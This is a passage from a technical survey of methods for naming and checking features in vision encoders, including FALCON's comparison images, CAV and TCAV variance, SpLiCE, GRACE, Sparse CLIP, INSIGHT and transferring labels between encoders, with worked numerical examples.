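When α is 0.34, the length of h_μ is at most 0.73 for a group of four features and 0.65 for a group of five. Groups of five or more could therefore never have a comparison image at that threshold, but Kalibhat and colleagues allow a lower α for groups, which would loosen this limit.

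Requiring comparison images to be low on every feature also excludes some useful ones. For example, images of fly agarics are high on DINO's feature 763, so they cannot be comparison images for the morel pair, 763 and 1927. But they would show that "mushroom" does not distinguish the pair from feature 763 alone.

Kalibhat and colleagues mark one of their DINO pairs as having no comparison images. The length limit is an unlikely reason. DINO's average entry of about 0.021 implies an average cosine of at least 2,048 × 0.021² ≈ 0.9 between probe images, so a threshold of 0.7 should exclude very little. For SimCLR, the same calculation guarantees an average of only about 0.1. A fixed β is therefore stricter for some encoders than for others, and the empty DINO case remains puzzling. They do not report how often this happens. Many group labels still contain "white" or "head", so the filter may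 often remove few words.

### What a deleted word leaves out

The comparison images for the komondor feature show that a white dog is not enough to activate it, but they don't show whether a dog is necessary. Testing that would require images of corded things that are not dogs, such as mops. The filter doesn't collect these because it selects only images on which the feature's activation is low.

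The final label therefore describes what distinguishes the feature's images from similar ones, which may be a poor guide to everything that activates the feature. Here the label still implies a dog because it includes "Komondor". If only "shaggy" and "corded" had remained, a reader might expect the feature to activate strongly on rugs. Listing the deleted words next to the remaining ones would prevent this misreading.

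The filter can also remove the word it should keep. If a second feature also responds to corded coats, a komondor photograph may resemble the average even when the target feature is low on it. The photograph then becomes a comparison image, and the filter removes "komondor".

### Subtracting shared meaning by degrees

Bouanani and colleagues call FALCON's deletion of words brittle, because a word can be partly relevant. Their method, CSP, instead reduces the scores of words that also fit the comparison images. For each of a feature's 30 most activating images, it finds the nearest image in CLIP's space on which the feature is below its mean. There is no similarity threshold, so the search doesn't come up empty, but the nearest image may still be a poor match. If x and y are the CLIP vectors of the two images, scaled to length 1, CSP computes

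v = x − γ(x · y)y

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to subtract. Suppose CLIP's space had one axis for cartons and one for cats, with a cat in a carton at (0.6, 0.8) and a cat alone at (0, 1):

| γ | v | Score of "carton" | Score of "cat" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 0 |

CSP adds up these vectors for all the pairs, with more weight on stronger activations, and picks the label whose text vector has the highest dot product with the sum.

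To test the labels, Bouanani and colleagues generated pictures from them and measured how strongly the features responded, as a percentage of their maximum response to real images. For 200 ResNet-50 features, CSP with γ = 1 reached 34.4%, compared with 31.1% for CLIP-Dissect and 28.2% for SemanticLens, which averages the CLIP vectors of the top images without using comparison images. For ResNet-101, the figures were 37.1%, 36.2% and 35.3%. The gains are modest, and some of the lead over SemanticLens may come from the weighting by activation.

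The individual cases are more informative. Other methods labelled one sparse autoencoder latent "spider" or "garden spider", while CSP chose "spider web". The latent's fifth-strongest image shows a web with no spider, which is evidence that the latent can activate without one. But CSP labelled an elephant latent "elephant tree", which is a plant. The comparison images showed other animals from the same habitat, so subtracting them removed most of the animal concept. With γ = 0.5, the label was "African elephant".

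Comparison images can also be too similar to the highly activating images. In a test on photographs of skin lesions, the two sets had an average cosine of 0.96. For a pair at that cosine, full subtraction leaves a vector only √(1 − 0.96²) = 0.28 long. When choosing among the dataset's eight diagnoses, CSP with γ = 1 did worse than SemanticLens. CSP with γ = 0.5 gave the best result in the test, with more specific labels that GPT-5.2 proposed after seeing both sets of images.

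Giving a model both sets of images also helped with ordinary photographs. Bouanani and colleagues asked vision-language models to describe what appeared in the highly activating images but not in the comparison images. Of 600 labels for 200 latents, 529 were distinct, compared with 390 when the models were given only the highly activating images. Adding the comparison images also made the labels track the latents' activations better for all but one model.

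### Comparison images in CAVs

A CAV needs comparison images too, but these are usually a random sample, as in *FastCAV* (2025), rather than close matches. They also help determine the CAV's direction, whereas FALCON's comparison images affect only the label of a feature that already exists.

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, work this out for the simplest CAV, the difference of means. Let the concept images have mean activations μ_C and covariance Σ_C, and the comparison images μ_R and Σ_R. With n_C and n_R images, the CAV has

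mean μ_C − μ_R and covariance Σ_C / n_C + Σ_R / n_R

Using more images makes the CAV vary less from sample to sample but doesn't change its mean, which depends on the kind of comparison images. Suppose three features respond to stripes, animals and grass, and the "striped" images, mostly zebras, average (4, 3, 3). Subtracting the average of random images, (1, 1, 1), gives the direction (3, 2, 2), which partly represents animals and grass. Subtracting the average of images of plain horses in a field, (1, 3, 3), gives (3, 0, 0), which represents only stripes.

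### Variation between random samples

Wenkmann and Garreau keep the concept images fixed and draw N random comparison images. They prove that the CAV's variance, summed over all features, falls in proportion to 1/N. This holds for the difference of means and, under mild conditions, for CAVs from logistic regression, a common linear classifier. In one ResNet-50 layer, the variance of the logistic regression CAVs followed roughly 7.7/N + 0.10 for N between 10 and 300. The theory has no constant term, but above about 77 images the constant in this fit is larger than the 1/N term. For the difference of means, the fit was 7.2/N + 0.01, which is much closer to the theory.

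The TCAV score may not converge in the same way, because it counts only the signs of the sensitivities. Suppose that of 100 zebra photographs, 60 always have a positive sensitivity, 20 always have a negative one, and 20 have a true sensitivity of zero. A tiny change in the CAV can flip the signs of the last 20. If they all flip together, the score jumps between 0.6 and 0.8 however large N is. In the same ResNet-50 layer, the fitted variance of the score levelled off at 0.0013, a standard deviation of about 0.04. Variation this small would rarely reverse a conclusion about an important concept, but it matters for concepts with scores near 0.5.

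Averaging the scores from s independent runs divides the variance of the score by s. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend splitting the comparison images over several runs to get a stable score. To get a stable direction, they recommend using the difference of means with as many images as possible in one run.

### A smoother score

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues argue against splitting the images. Each run then has fewer of them and a noisier CAV, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. They compute one CAV from all the images and replace the yes-or-no votes with gradual ones:

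score = average over the class of Φ(κ S(x) / τ(x))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. S(x) is the sensitivity for image x, and τ(x) is how much S(x) would typically vary if the CAV came from other samples. With κ = 1, each vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior preference for either sign. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the score has the same expected value as the average of s runs.

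If τ is 0.5 for each of the five zebra photographs in the earlier TCAV example, the votes are:

| Sensitivity | Original vote | κ = 1 | κ = 0.5 (matches 5 runs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Score | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The photograph with a sensitivity of 0.2 no longer counts as much as the one with 2.0. Schnoor and colleagues prove that, if the CAVs are normally distributed with a known covariance, the version that matches s runs never has a higher variance than the average of those runs. For a neutral concept, the variance for a single image is about a third lower. On bird photographs, the new scores ranked concepts almost exactly as the old ones did, so the main practical gain is a better indication of uncertainty.

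The bird test also exposed a problem that smoothing cannot solve. Some attributes are much more common in certain species, so a CAV made from all the images with and without an attribute may partly separate the species. Schnoor and colleagues computed a second direction for each attribute by comparing birds with and without it within each species, then averaging over species. The share of images with a positive sensitivity often differed considerably between the two directions.

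### Correlated concepts

Being free to choose the comparison images also makes manipulation possible. In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor and colleagues attack a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The attacker decides which sign to avoid for each class, then optimises the CAV so that as few images as possible have that sign. This can push a TCAV score towards 0 or 1. The attack is a worst case that works on the network's internal activations, so it doesn't show that someone could do the same by picking ordinary photographs. An earlier attack, in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), altered the concept images instead, for example to make "striped" seem unimportant for zebras.

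A CAV can be wrong even without an attacker. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained classifiers for 148 kinds of object on a ResNet-50 layer. For cars, for example, they collected 50 images without a car that the classifier had mistaken for cars, then trained a second classifier to separate these from other images without cars. The second classifiers were trained without any images labelled as containing their objects, but they still detected those objects with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the original classifiers and 50% for guessing. The two CAVs for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62.

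So high accuracy is weak evidence that a CAV represents the intended concept. The cosine similarity is less conclusive, because the first classifier selected the images used to train the second, which would make the two directions similar anyway. Some of the misclassified images may also share features with the concept, as a bus has wheels and windows like a car. But generated images that strongly activate the original car CAV contain vegetation and road.

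*ICON decomposition* (2026) describes the same weakness in importance scores, where one concept's score includes contributions from correlated concepts. Part of the problem, as *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) notes, is that the usual methods fit each CAV separately, so nothing stops correlated concepts from getting similar directions.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that CAVs generally matched their concepts better when training used masks marking where the object is. With masks, the car CAV responded more to shiny metal and less to the road. Giving each channel the same weight everywhere in the image also helped. Without this, the building CAV often relied on the upper corners, perhaps to detect sky.

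They also tried subtracting the direction learned from the mistakes, much as CSP subtracts a comparison image. This made the vegetation and road far less prominent in the generated images for cars. A more direct option is to add the mistaken images to the comparison set and retrain the CAV. The comparison images would then resemble the concept images in most respects except the concept itself, as FALCON's are meant to.

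## Reading words from a shared image and text space

CLIP embeds images and text in a shared space, so a feature can be explained with word vectors instead of by finding captions for its example images. Word vectors can either replace the learned directions in a decomposition or name them. This works only to the extent that a direction means the same thing for images as for text.

### Writing an image as a sum of words

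Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, approximate the vector of an image by a weighted sum of word vectors. Their vocabulary consists of the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the LAION-400M captions, without near-duplicates. If C is the matrix with one column per entry and z is the image vector, SpLiCE finds the weights w that minimise

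‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ Σ w_i, with every w_i ≥ 0

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total weight, which pushes most weights to exactly zero and typically leaves 5 to 20 words per image. Bhalla and colleagues rule out negative weights because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. CLIP also doesn't place opposites in opposite directions. Even after the correction described below, the average cosine similarity between a word and the same word preceded by "not" was 0.61.

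Suppose the space has two dimensions, and the vocabulary is "dog" at (1, 0), "snow" at (0, 1) and "husky" at (0.8, 0.6). With λ = 0.25, the best weights are:

| Image | Vector | dog | snow | husky | Cosine of sum with image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Husky | (0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Husky in deep snow | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Dog on a beach | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

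The husky's vector also equals 0.8 × dog + 0.6 × snow, but "husky" alone gives the same vector with less total weight. The penalty shrinks the weight on "husky" from 1 to 0.75, and SpLiCE then rescales the sum to length 1 to compensate. The dog on the beach would need a negative weight on "snow", which SpLiCE does not allow, so its reconstruction remains inexact.

### The gap between image and text vectors

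Bhalla and colleagues found that CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in two separate cones. CLIP's training doesn't force them into the same region of the space. On COCO, the average cosine similarity was about 0.3 between two images and between two captions, but about 0 between an image and a caption.

For example, suppose a photograph of a dog is at (0.8, 0.6, 0) and one of a car is at (0.8, −0.6, 0), while the word "dog" is at (0, 0.6, 0.8) and "car" is at (0, −0.6, 0.8). The dog photograph is closer to "dog" than to "car", but its cosine with "dog" is only 0.36, and no sum of the two words with non-negative weights gets any closer. The cosine is low because the first coordinate only marks a vector as an image and the third only marks it as text.

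SpLiCE subtracts the average image vector from every image vector and the average word vector from every word vector, then rescales the results to length 1. In the example, the averages are (0.8, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.8), and the vectors for the dog photograph and the word "dog" both become (0, 1, 0). SpLiCE adds the image average back to turn a sum of word vectors into an ordinary CLIP vector.

This subtraction could also remove something meaningful. To check, Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the average image vector and got "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post". These words are mostly about photographs in general, so the correction seems to remove little about particular subjects. But the correction only shifts each cone, so any difference in shape between the cones remains.

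### What the words preserve

SpLiCE preserves CLIP's classifications fairly well. With 20 to 35 words per image, accuracy when classifying from class names alone fell from 90% to 86% on Caltech101, a set of object photographs, and from 67% to 66% on SUN397, a set of scenes. But the reconstructed vectors were often no closer to the originals than sums of random directions.

Bhalla and colleagues explain this by arguing that a CLIP vector contains both the meaning of an image and non-semantic "noise", and that words can capture only the meaning. The accuracy figures fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because classification by class name compares the image with text vectors, so anything that text vectors can't represent has little effect on the result. The unexplained part could be noise or visual information without a short name, such as an unusual texture.

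They also report that sums of 512 words match CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the CLIP vector has only 512 numbers, so a sum of that many words has about as many degrees of freedom as the vector it describes.

SpLiCE also assumes that combining concepts adds their vectors. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by placing two ImageNet pictures in opposite corners of a blank image. On average, the best approximation to the combined image's vector was 0.48 times one picture's vector plus 0.45 times the other's, close to a simple average. But the approximation had a cosine of only 0.76 with the actual vector, so it missed about 42% of that vector's squared length.

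Some of the words reveal real patterns in a dataset. SpLiCE assigned "lilac flowers" to ImageNet's monarch butterflies, and nearly half of the validation images of these butterflies contain purple flowers. It also assigned "doll" to kimonos, although every picture showed a real person. That word reflects an association in CLIP, perhaps from captions in its training data.

### Keeping the similarities between images

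SpLiCE solves a separate problem for each image. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) instead train one model, GRACE, that assigns words to any image or video, in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*. They argue that reconstructing image vectors closely from words is the wrong target, because image and text vectors are arranged differently. They train GRACE mainly to preserve the similarities between images.

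For each image, GRACE computes the cosine with every word. A small network then multiplies each cosine by a number between 0 and 1, which can suppress a redundant synonym. A softmax turns the results into weights w that add up to 1, and the reconstruction is

z̃ = wᵀCQ

Here each row of C is a word vector. Q is a learned orthogonal matrix, so it can rotate or reflect the word vectors together without changing the angles between them. Q moves the words towards the images, while SpLiCE does this by subtraction, which shifts the words.

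One part of the training objective penalises changes in the cosines between images. If two photographs have a cosine of 0.8, their reconstructions should too. Every vector could turn by 90° without changing these cosines, so another term rewards each reconstruction for being closer to its own original than to other images. The remaining terms favour few words per image and similar words for images of the same category.

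Peirone and colleagues tested GRACE on videos with the Perception Encoder, a recent relative of CLIP. They compared GRACE's results with people's ratings of how similar two videos were in actions, subjects, objects and location. GRACE's word weights had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with the ratings, compared with 0.51 for SpLiCE's weights and 0.52 for the original encoder. The vectors rebuilt from GRACE's weights had a correlation of only 0.42.

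GRACE and SpLiCE both made image classification much less accurate. With CLIP ViT-B/32, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 61.9% to 48.0% using GRACE and to 42.9% using SpLiCE. On flower species, GRACE reduced it from 63.4% to 32.1%. Short vocabulary entries don't describe such categories well. Bhalla and colleagues had already noted that one or two words can't easily describe a red-breasted merganser, and that adding the class names to the vocabulary helped considerably.

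GRACE's words can also be strange. "Tokyo" was the strongest word for rickshaws, and "casio g", apparently from a brand of watch, was among the strongest for cassette players, digital clocks and oscilloscopes. Peirone and colleagues interpret such words as signs of bias. The words reflect something the pictures share, such as a digital display, but they would mislead a reader who took them literally.

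### Training the shared space to be sparse

Another option is to train a new CLIP whose own features are easier to name. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) changed the usual architecture by setting negative outputs to zero and widening the final layer by a factor of 72, to 55,296 features. They then trained a ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer, from scratch on 2.2 billion image-text pairs with CLIP's usual objective.

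This produces sparse vectors without an explicit penalty. The cosine of two vectors without negative entries can't be negative, and it is 0 only if no feature is active in both. Training lowers the similarity of wrong pairs, so it pushes unrelated images and captions to use different features. A wide layer leaves more room for this. In the sparser of the two final models, ImageNet pictures activated about 344 features on average.

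The less sparse model averaged 75.6% on six image classification benchmarks, compared with 75.1% for an ordinary CLIP trained as a baseline. It did slightly worse than the baseline on ImageNet (77.1% against 78.0%) and at finding the right COCO photograph for a caption (43.7% against 45.5%). Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse models concentrate on an image's main subject, while captions often mention several things. The wider layer also increased the vision encoder's parameter count by 14%, so the gains may not come from sparsity.

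Qin and colleagues name a feature by running 98,619 words through the text encoder and picking the ones that activate the feature most. This doesn't require example images, but the top words can be checked against the top images. The words and images agreed for most features. For example, the images for one feature include British currency, buildings and food, and its words are mostly names of British cities. "British" would be a better label than any one of those cities, so the top word still needs interpretation.

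Most features responded to both images and text, whereas most features that earlier sparse autoencoders found in CLIP's shared space responded to only one of the two. The features also seemed more consistent. ImageNet pictures that activated the same feature had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 in a standard CLIP model, against 0.52 for the better of two sets of autoencoder latents and 0.49 for the dataset as a whole. This measures how similar the pictures are but doesn't test whether the features' names are right, which Qin and colleagues support mainly with examples.

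They also followed individual features through training. One responded first to goatees, then to the actor Ryan Gosling, and finally to the footballer David Beckham. A label therefore describes a feature at one checkpoint, and further training can make it wrong.

### Naming a hierarchy of learned concepts

For an existing encoder, the directions can be learned from images instead of taken from the vocabulary. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) contrasts SpLiCE, which uses a fixed dictionary of words, with DN-CBM, which learns its dictionary from images. DN-CBM trains a sparse autoencoder and names each latent after the closest word. *INSIGHT* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) extends this to concepts that have a location in the image and form a hierarchy.

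INSIGHT starts with CLIP-DINOiser, a version of CLIP ViT-B/16 that produces a vector for each image patch and reduces noise by averaging the vectors of patches whose DINO features would be similar. A sparse autoencoder then represents each patch with about 12 of its 8,192 latents. During training, the autoencoder must reconstruct the patch using only a small first group of latents, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to all 8,192. The early latents therefore learn general concepts, and the later ones add details.

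To find out which concepts belong together, Wittenmayer and colleagues measure how often latent j′ is active on the patches where latent j is active:

D(j, j′) = (activation of j on patches where j′ is also active) / (total activation of j)

If this score is at least 0.75, j′ becomes a parent of j. Suppose a latent for alloy wheels has activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1 on four patches, and a latent for cars is active on the first three. Those three patches account for 9 of the wheel latent's total activation of 10, so the score is 0.9 and "car" becomes a parent of "alloy wheels". The score in the other direction is low because most car patches contain no wheel.

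The hierarchy also helps with naming. A later latent represents only what its parents leave out, and the word closest to that remainder may have nothing to do with the concept. In one example, the closest name for a baked potato latent was "Inspiron", a line of laptops. After Wittenmayer and colleagues added the direction of its parent, "potatoes", the closest name was "baked potato". They also place each candidate word in sentences suited to nouns, verbs and adjectives, because the usual "a photo of a ..." favours nouns.

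INSIGHT located annotated object parts better than four other methods. On average, its best-matching concept overlapped with the annotated part by 44%, compared with 32% for the next best method. A linear classifier using only the latents reached 78.9% on ImageNet, close to the 80.2% reached with ordinary CLIP vectors.

The evidence for the names is weaker. Wittenmayer and colleagues asked people to describe about 900 concepts in one or two words, then used a sentence-similarity model to compare the answers with INSIGHT's names. INSIGHT's names were significantly closer to the answers than randomly chosen names were, but this is a weak test, since even "furniture" would usually be closer than a random name to people's descriptions of a sun lounger. In the family of concepts around "sun lounger", the relationships made sense but several names were too general. Wittenmayer and colleagues suggest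 that the vocabulary may lack the right words, or that CLIP may not match images and text well enough at this level of detail.

### Encoders without a text side

Most of the encoders that FALCON explains, such as SimCLR and DINO, have no text encoder. *Text2Concept* (Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, 2023) showed that a linear map can often connect them to one. The method passes ImageNet pictures through both the encoder and CLIP ViT-B/16, then fits a matrix W and an offset b so that Wh + b, where h is the encoder's vector for a picture, approximates CLIP's vector for the same picture. The same map can be reused for any word.

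If t is the text vector for "red food", the dot product with a mapped image is

t · (Wh + b) = (Wᵀt) · h + t · b

So Wᵀt is a CAV in the encoder's own space, obtained without any photographs of red food. If W has the rows (1, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 1), and t is (0.8, 0.6), the CAV is (0.8, 0.7, 0.6), with one weight for each of the encoder's three features. Moayeri and colleagues actually compare vectors in CLIP's space by cosine, which also divides by the length of the mapped vector.

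This simple map worked surprisingly well. Self-supervised vision transformers reached 85% accuracy when sorting ImageNet pictures into 17 broad categories using only the category names. Moayeri and colleagues also scored pictures on 28 attributes from RIVAL10, a dataset with attribute annotations, and trained a linear classifier on the scores. It identified the class 93.8% of the time, close to the 94.5% possible with the annotated attributes.

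Yet the attribute scores were only moderately accurate. A picture with an attribute scored higher than one without it about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. High class accuracy is poor evidence that the 28 directions match their names, because the classifier needs only scores that differ between classes.

Moayeri and colleagues argue that an affine map, meaning a matrix plus an offset, changes the content of a representation very little. The map can't add information that the encoder lacks, but it can amplify a weak direction or discard a strong one. If an encoder separates two textures that CLIP treats alike, nothing in fitting the map favors preserving the difference, and no word will reveal it.

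### Starting from a word

A CAV from text doesn't show where the concept is in the picture. In *CE-FAM*, Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) use a word to combine a classifier's activation maps. They attach a small network to the classifier and train it to predict CLIP's image vector from the average activation of each channel in several of the classifier's layers. A word's score is the dot product of this prediction and the word's text vector.

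CE-FAM then draws a Grad-CAM heatmap for the word's score instead of a class score. In effect, it starts with a word and finds a weighted group of channels for it, whereas FALCON forms a group first and then searches for words to describe it. CE-FAM makes one heatmap per layer and favors the layer where masking the most important channels lowers the word's score most.

Kuroki and Yamasaki tested the heatmaps by measuring how much each one overlapped the annotated region, scaled so that 0 is chance level and 1 is ideal. They counted scores above 0.5 as hits. On Broden's objects, parts, colours and materials, CE-FAM's hit rate for a ResNet-50 was 24.7%, compared with 19.9% for CLIP-Dissect, which links words to single channels. Each method could use the best of four candidate regions. CLIP-Dissect did better on colours, with 27.0% compared with 11.4% for CE-FAM, so single channels may be enough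 for simple concepts.

CE-FAM's advantage was much larger on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. CLIP-Dissect's top candidate was a hit for 1.3% of regions, and CE-FAM's was a hit for 19.3%, which is still low.

### Whether the encoder uses the concepts

All these methods can describe a vector well in words even if the encoder computed it in some other way. The husky example had two exact descriptions, "husky" and "dog plus snow", and SpLiCE chose between them by total weight, regardless of how the encoder recognised the animal.

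CE-FAM has a similar problem, because its heatmaps depend partly on the model that supplies the words. When Kuroki and Yamasaki trained its added network to imitate SigLIP instead of CLIP, the hit rate rose from 24.7% to 29.5%, even though the ResNet-50 classifier was the same.

A common test is to remove the most important concepts and see whether the prediction changes. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* does this for EZPC, a method that splits CLIP's class scores into contributions from named concepts. Removing the ten largest contributions changed 16.9% of predictions, while removing ten random ones changed 1.4%. The paper concludes that CLIP causally uses the directions for these concepts.

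But the test subtracts the contributions from EZPC's reconstructed score without rerunning the encoder. If a score of 0.9 is the sum of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, removing the largest part lowers it most, whatever the parts are called. The test shows that a few concepts dominate EZPC's sum, but it doesn't show that CLIP computes with them.

EZPC's names also need separate evidence. With the original word vectors as its concept directions, its accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes was close to zero, so it has to adjust them. The adjusted directions have an average cosine of 0.65 with their original words, which is lower than the average of 0.69 between the vectors of two different words. Cosines between different words are this high because text vectors lie in a narrow cone. A better test would be whether each adjusted direction is closer to its own word than to the others.

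Bhalla and colleagues set the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero for photographs of faces. Accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy on gender fell only from 97% to 96%. This shows that the words isolate the right information in the reconstructed vector, but not that the encoder originally stored information about glasses along those two directions. The remaining accuracy of 69% suggests that other words still carried some of the information.

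In a related test, they trained a classifier on the word weights of images of land birds and waterbirds, most of them shown against their usual backgrounds. Removing words such as "forest" and "bamboo" raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 48% to 60%. The words clearly affected the predictions, but the classifier had been trained to use their weights.

When Peirone and colleagues deleted one of the words that two similar videos shared, the videos' similarity fell sharply with SpLiCE but hardly changed with GRACE. They present GRACE's stability as robustness to a wrong word. It also means that the remaining GRACE words largely make up for the deleted one, so the test can't establish that any single word is necessary.

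Sparse CLIP avoids part of the problem, because its named features are the encoder's actual outputs. Qin and colleagues connected the encoder to a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and asked it to name the main subject of each of 50,000 ImageNet pictures. For each picture, they used the text encoder to find the features most active for the correct class name and set them to zero. They also raised the features for another class chosen at random. The answers moved away from the correct class and towards the new one. Changing one or two features worked best, while making large changes to many features often produced garbled answers.

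This is good evidence that the features found through words carry those words' meanings for the language model. It doesn't show how the earlier layers produce the features, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their findings don't transfer directly to existing CLIP models. INSIGHT works with an existing CLIP, but the evidence of this kind for its names so far consists of individual cases. In one, turning off the "zebra" concept and strengthening "farm horse" changed the animals in a caption from zebras to horses.

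Kuroki and Yamasaki tested an explanation by changing the picture itself. A ResNet-50 had mistaken an indigo bunting, a blue bird, for a goldfinch, and CE-FAM gave "yellow" a large negative contribution to the correct class. When they masked the yellow patches, the network classified the bird correctly. Because the whole network processes the altered picture, this tests the classifier rather than a reconstruction. But masking a patch also removes its shape and texture, so the test would have been more convincing if they had changed only the colour, or masked equally large patches elsewhere for comparison.

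## Transferring labels between encoders

FALCON's labels apply only to the encoder they were made for. Feature 10 of a SimCLR network responds to komondors, but feature 10 of a MoCo network could respond to anything, because each network's coordinates acquire their meanings separately during training. Labelling the second network from scratch means repeating the search for example images, captions and comparison images. It would take less work to match its features to labelled features in the first network and copy the labels across.

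### A linear map from the new encoder

Kalibhat and colleagues run the same images through both encoders and fit a matrix Z that predicts the labelled encoder's features from the new encoder's:

minimise ‖Zᵀ H_new − H_labelled‖²

H_new and H_labelled contain the two encoders' vectors, with one column per image. For each labelled feature, Z has one weight for every new feature. A new feature receives the label if its weight is more than four standard deviations above the mean weight. Unlike Text2Concept's map to CLIP, which works for any word, this map can only transfer existing labels.

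Suppose the new encoder has 100 features, and the map predicts the komondor feature with weights of 0.6 on feature A, 0.5 on B, 0.3 on C and 0 on the rest. The mean of these 100 weights is 0.014 and their standard deviation is 0.082, so the cutoff is about 0.34. A and B receive the label "shaggy, coat, komondor, corded", and C does not. Now take three images on which C is zero:

| Image | A | B | Predicted komondor feature |
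| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Komondor | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| Pineapple | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Mop | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The prediction is highest when A and B are both high, so the label describes the group {A, B} and could be wrong for either feature alone.

The cutoff can also lose a label. In any set of weights, at most one in 17 can lie at least four standard deviations above the mean. So if a labelled feature depended equally on 40 of 512 new features, none of the 40 would pass the cutoff, even if the map predicted the labelled feature perfectly.

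### From SimCLR to MoCo

Kalibhat and colleagues demonstrate the method on seven SimCLR features, including these five:

| SimCLR feature | Label | MoCo features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | shaggy, coat, komondor, corded | 139, 417 |
| 499 | pineapple, fruit, tropical | 139, 246 |
| 56 | car wheel, tire, hubcap | 418, 511 |
| 116 | wild dog, brown coat, spotted | 68, 412, 435 |
| 280 | stair railing, staircase | 24 |

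The top images of the MoCo features reportedly match the transferred labels closely. Only the staircase feature maps to a single MoCo feature. MoCo's feature 139 receives both the komondor label and the pineapple label, so neither label describes it fully. Perhaps the feature paired with it determines which label applies, as with DINO's feature 763.

Kalibhat and colleagues give only examples as evidence, and don't report how many labelled features found a match or how many matches were wrong. SimCLR and MoCo are also an easy pair to match, since both learn from ImageNet with similar self-supervised tasks. The demonstration is too narrow to support their conclusion that vision models learn mostly similar concepts regardless of how they were trained.

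### Checking that the concept is there

Fitting Z produces weights even for a labelled feature that has no counterpart in the new encoder. A failed transfer would give a poor prediction, so the quality of the fit matters as much as the largest weights. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, use the quality of fit to compare networks. They use CRAFT to find concepts in one network, then predict the amount of each concept in an image from the other network's activations. A penalty on the weights favours predictions that use few features. The correlation between predicted and actual amounts measures how well the second network represents the concept. In their illustration, both networks represent a sky background, but the second represents a blue jay's tail poorly.

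Kondapaneni and colleagues also warn against judging a match by its top images. Minimising squared error gives the most weight to large values, so a prediction can get the top images right and the rest wrong. For example, suppose a concept's actual amounts in five images are 10, 9, 3, 2 and 1, and the predicted amounts are 9, 10, 1, 2 and 3. The top two images are the same and the ordinary correlation is 0.93, but the other three are in reverse order and the rank correlation is only 0.5. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore also show the images where the prediction is much too high or too low. For the SimCLR labels, such images could reveal that a MoCo feature responds to other things besides komondors.

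### Words that encoders share

Kalibhat and colleagues also ran FALCON separately on six ResNet-50 encoders and compared the words in the labels:

| Encoder | Different words | Shared with SimCLR | In no other encoder's labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimCLR | 676 | – | 210 |
| SimSiam | 578 | 280 | 160 |
| MoCo | 559 | 268 | 159 |
| BYOL | 477 | 239 | 116 |
| SwAV | 417 | 194 | 128 |
| Supervised | 183 | 105 | 39 |

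SimCLR and MoCo share 268 words, which make up 40% of SimCLR's words and 48% of MoCo's. The supervised encoder shares 57% of its words with SimCLR, but its list is short and SimCLR's is the longest.

Two encoders can share a word without sharing a feature. "White" would count as shared even if it came from a feature for komondors in one encoder and a feature for sinks in another. Some overlap would also occur by chance, because FALCON used the same probe images and captions for every encoder. Two lists of 676 and 559 words drawn at random from a pool of 1,410 would share 268 words on average. Kalibhat and colleagues don't report a chance baseline.

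A word's absence from an encoder's labels also doesn't show that the encoder lacks the feature. "Eel", "sink" and "weimaraner" appear only in the supervised encoder's labels, but another encoder might have a feature for eels that fell below FALCON's thresholds or was labeled "fish". Matching features by their activations, as the linear map does, avoids both problems.

### One set of latents for several encoders

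*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) learns the correspondence between models together with the concepts. Each vision model has its own encoding and decoding weights, but all the models share the same 6,144 latents. At each training step, the method picks one model at random, turns its activations into a sparse code, and tries to reconstruct every model's activations for the same images from that code alone. If this works, a label written for a latent using one model's example images should also hold for the other models.

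The design assumes that the same few concepts can account for an image in every model. Thasarathan and colleagues trained it on image patches from ImageNet with DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised vision transformer (ViT). To measure how evenly a latent is used, they compute its firing entropy

FE = −(1 / log M) Σ p_i log p_i

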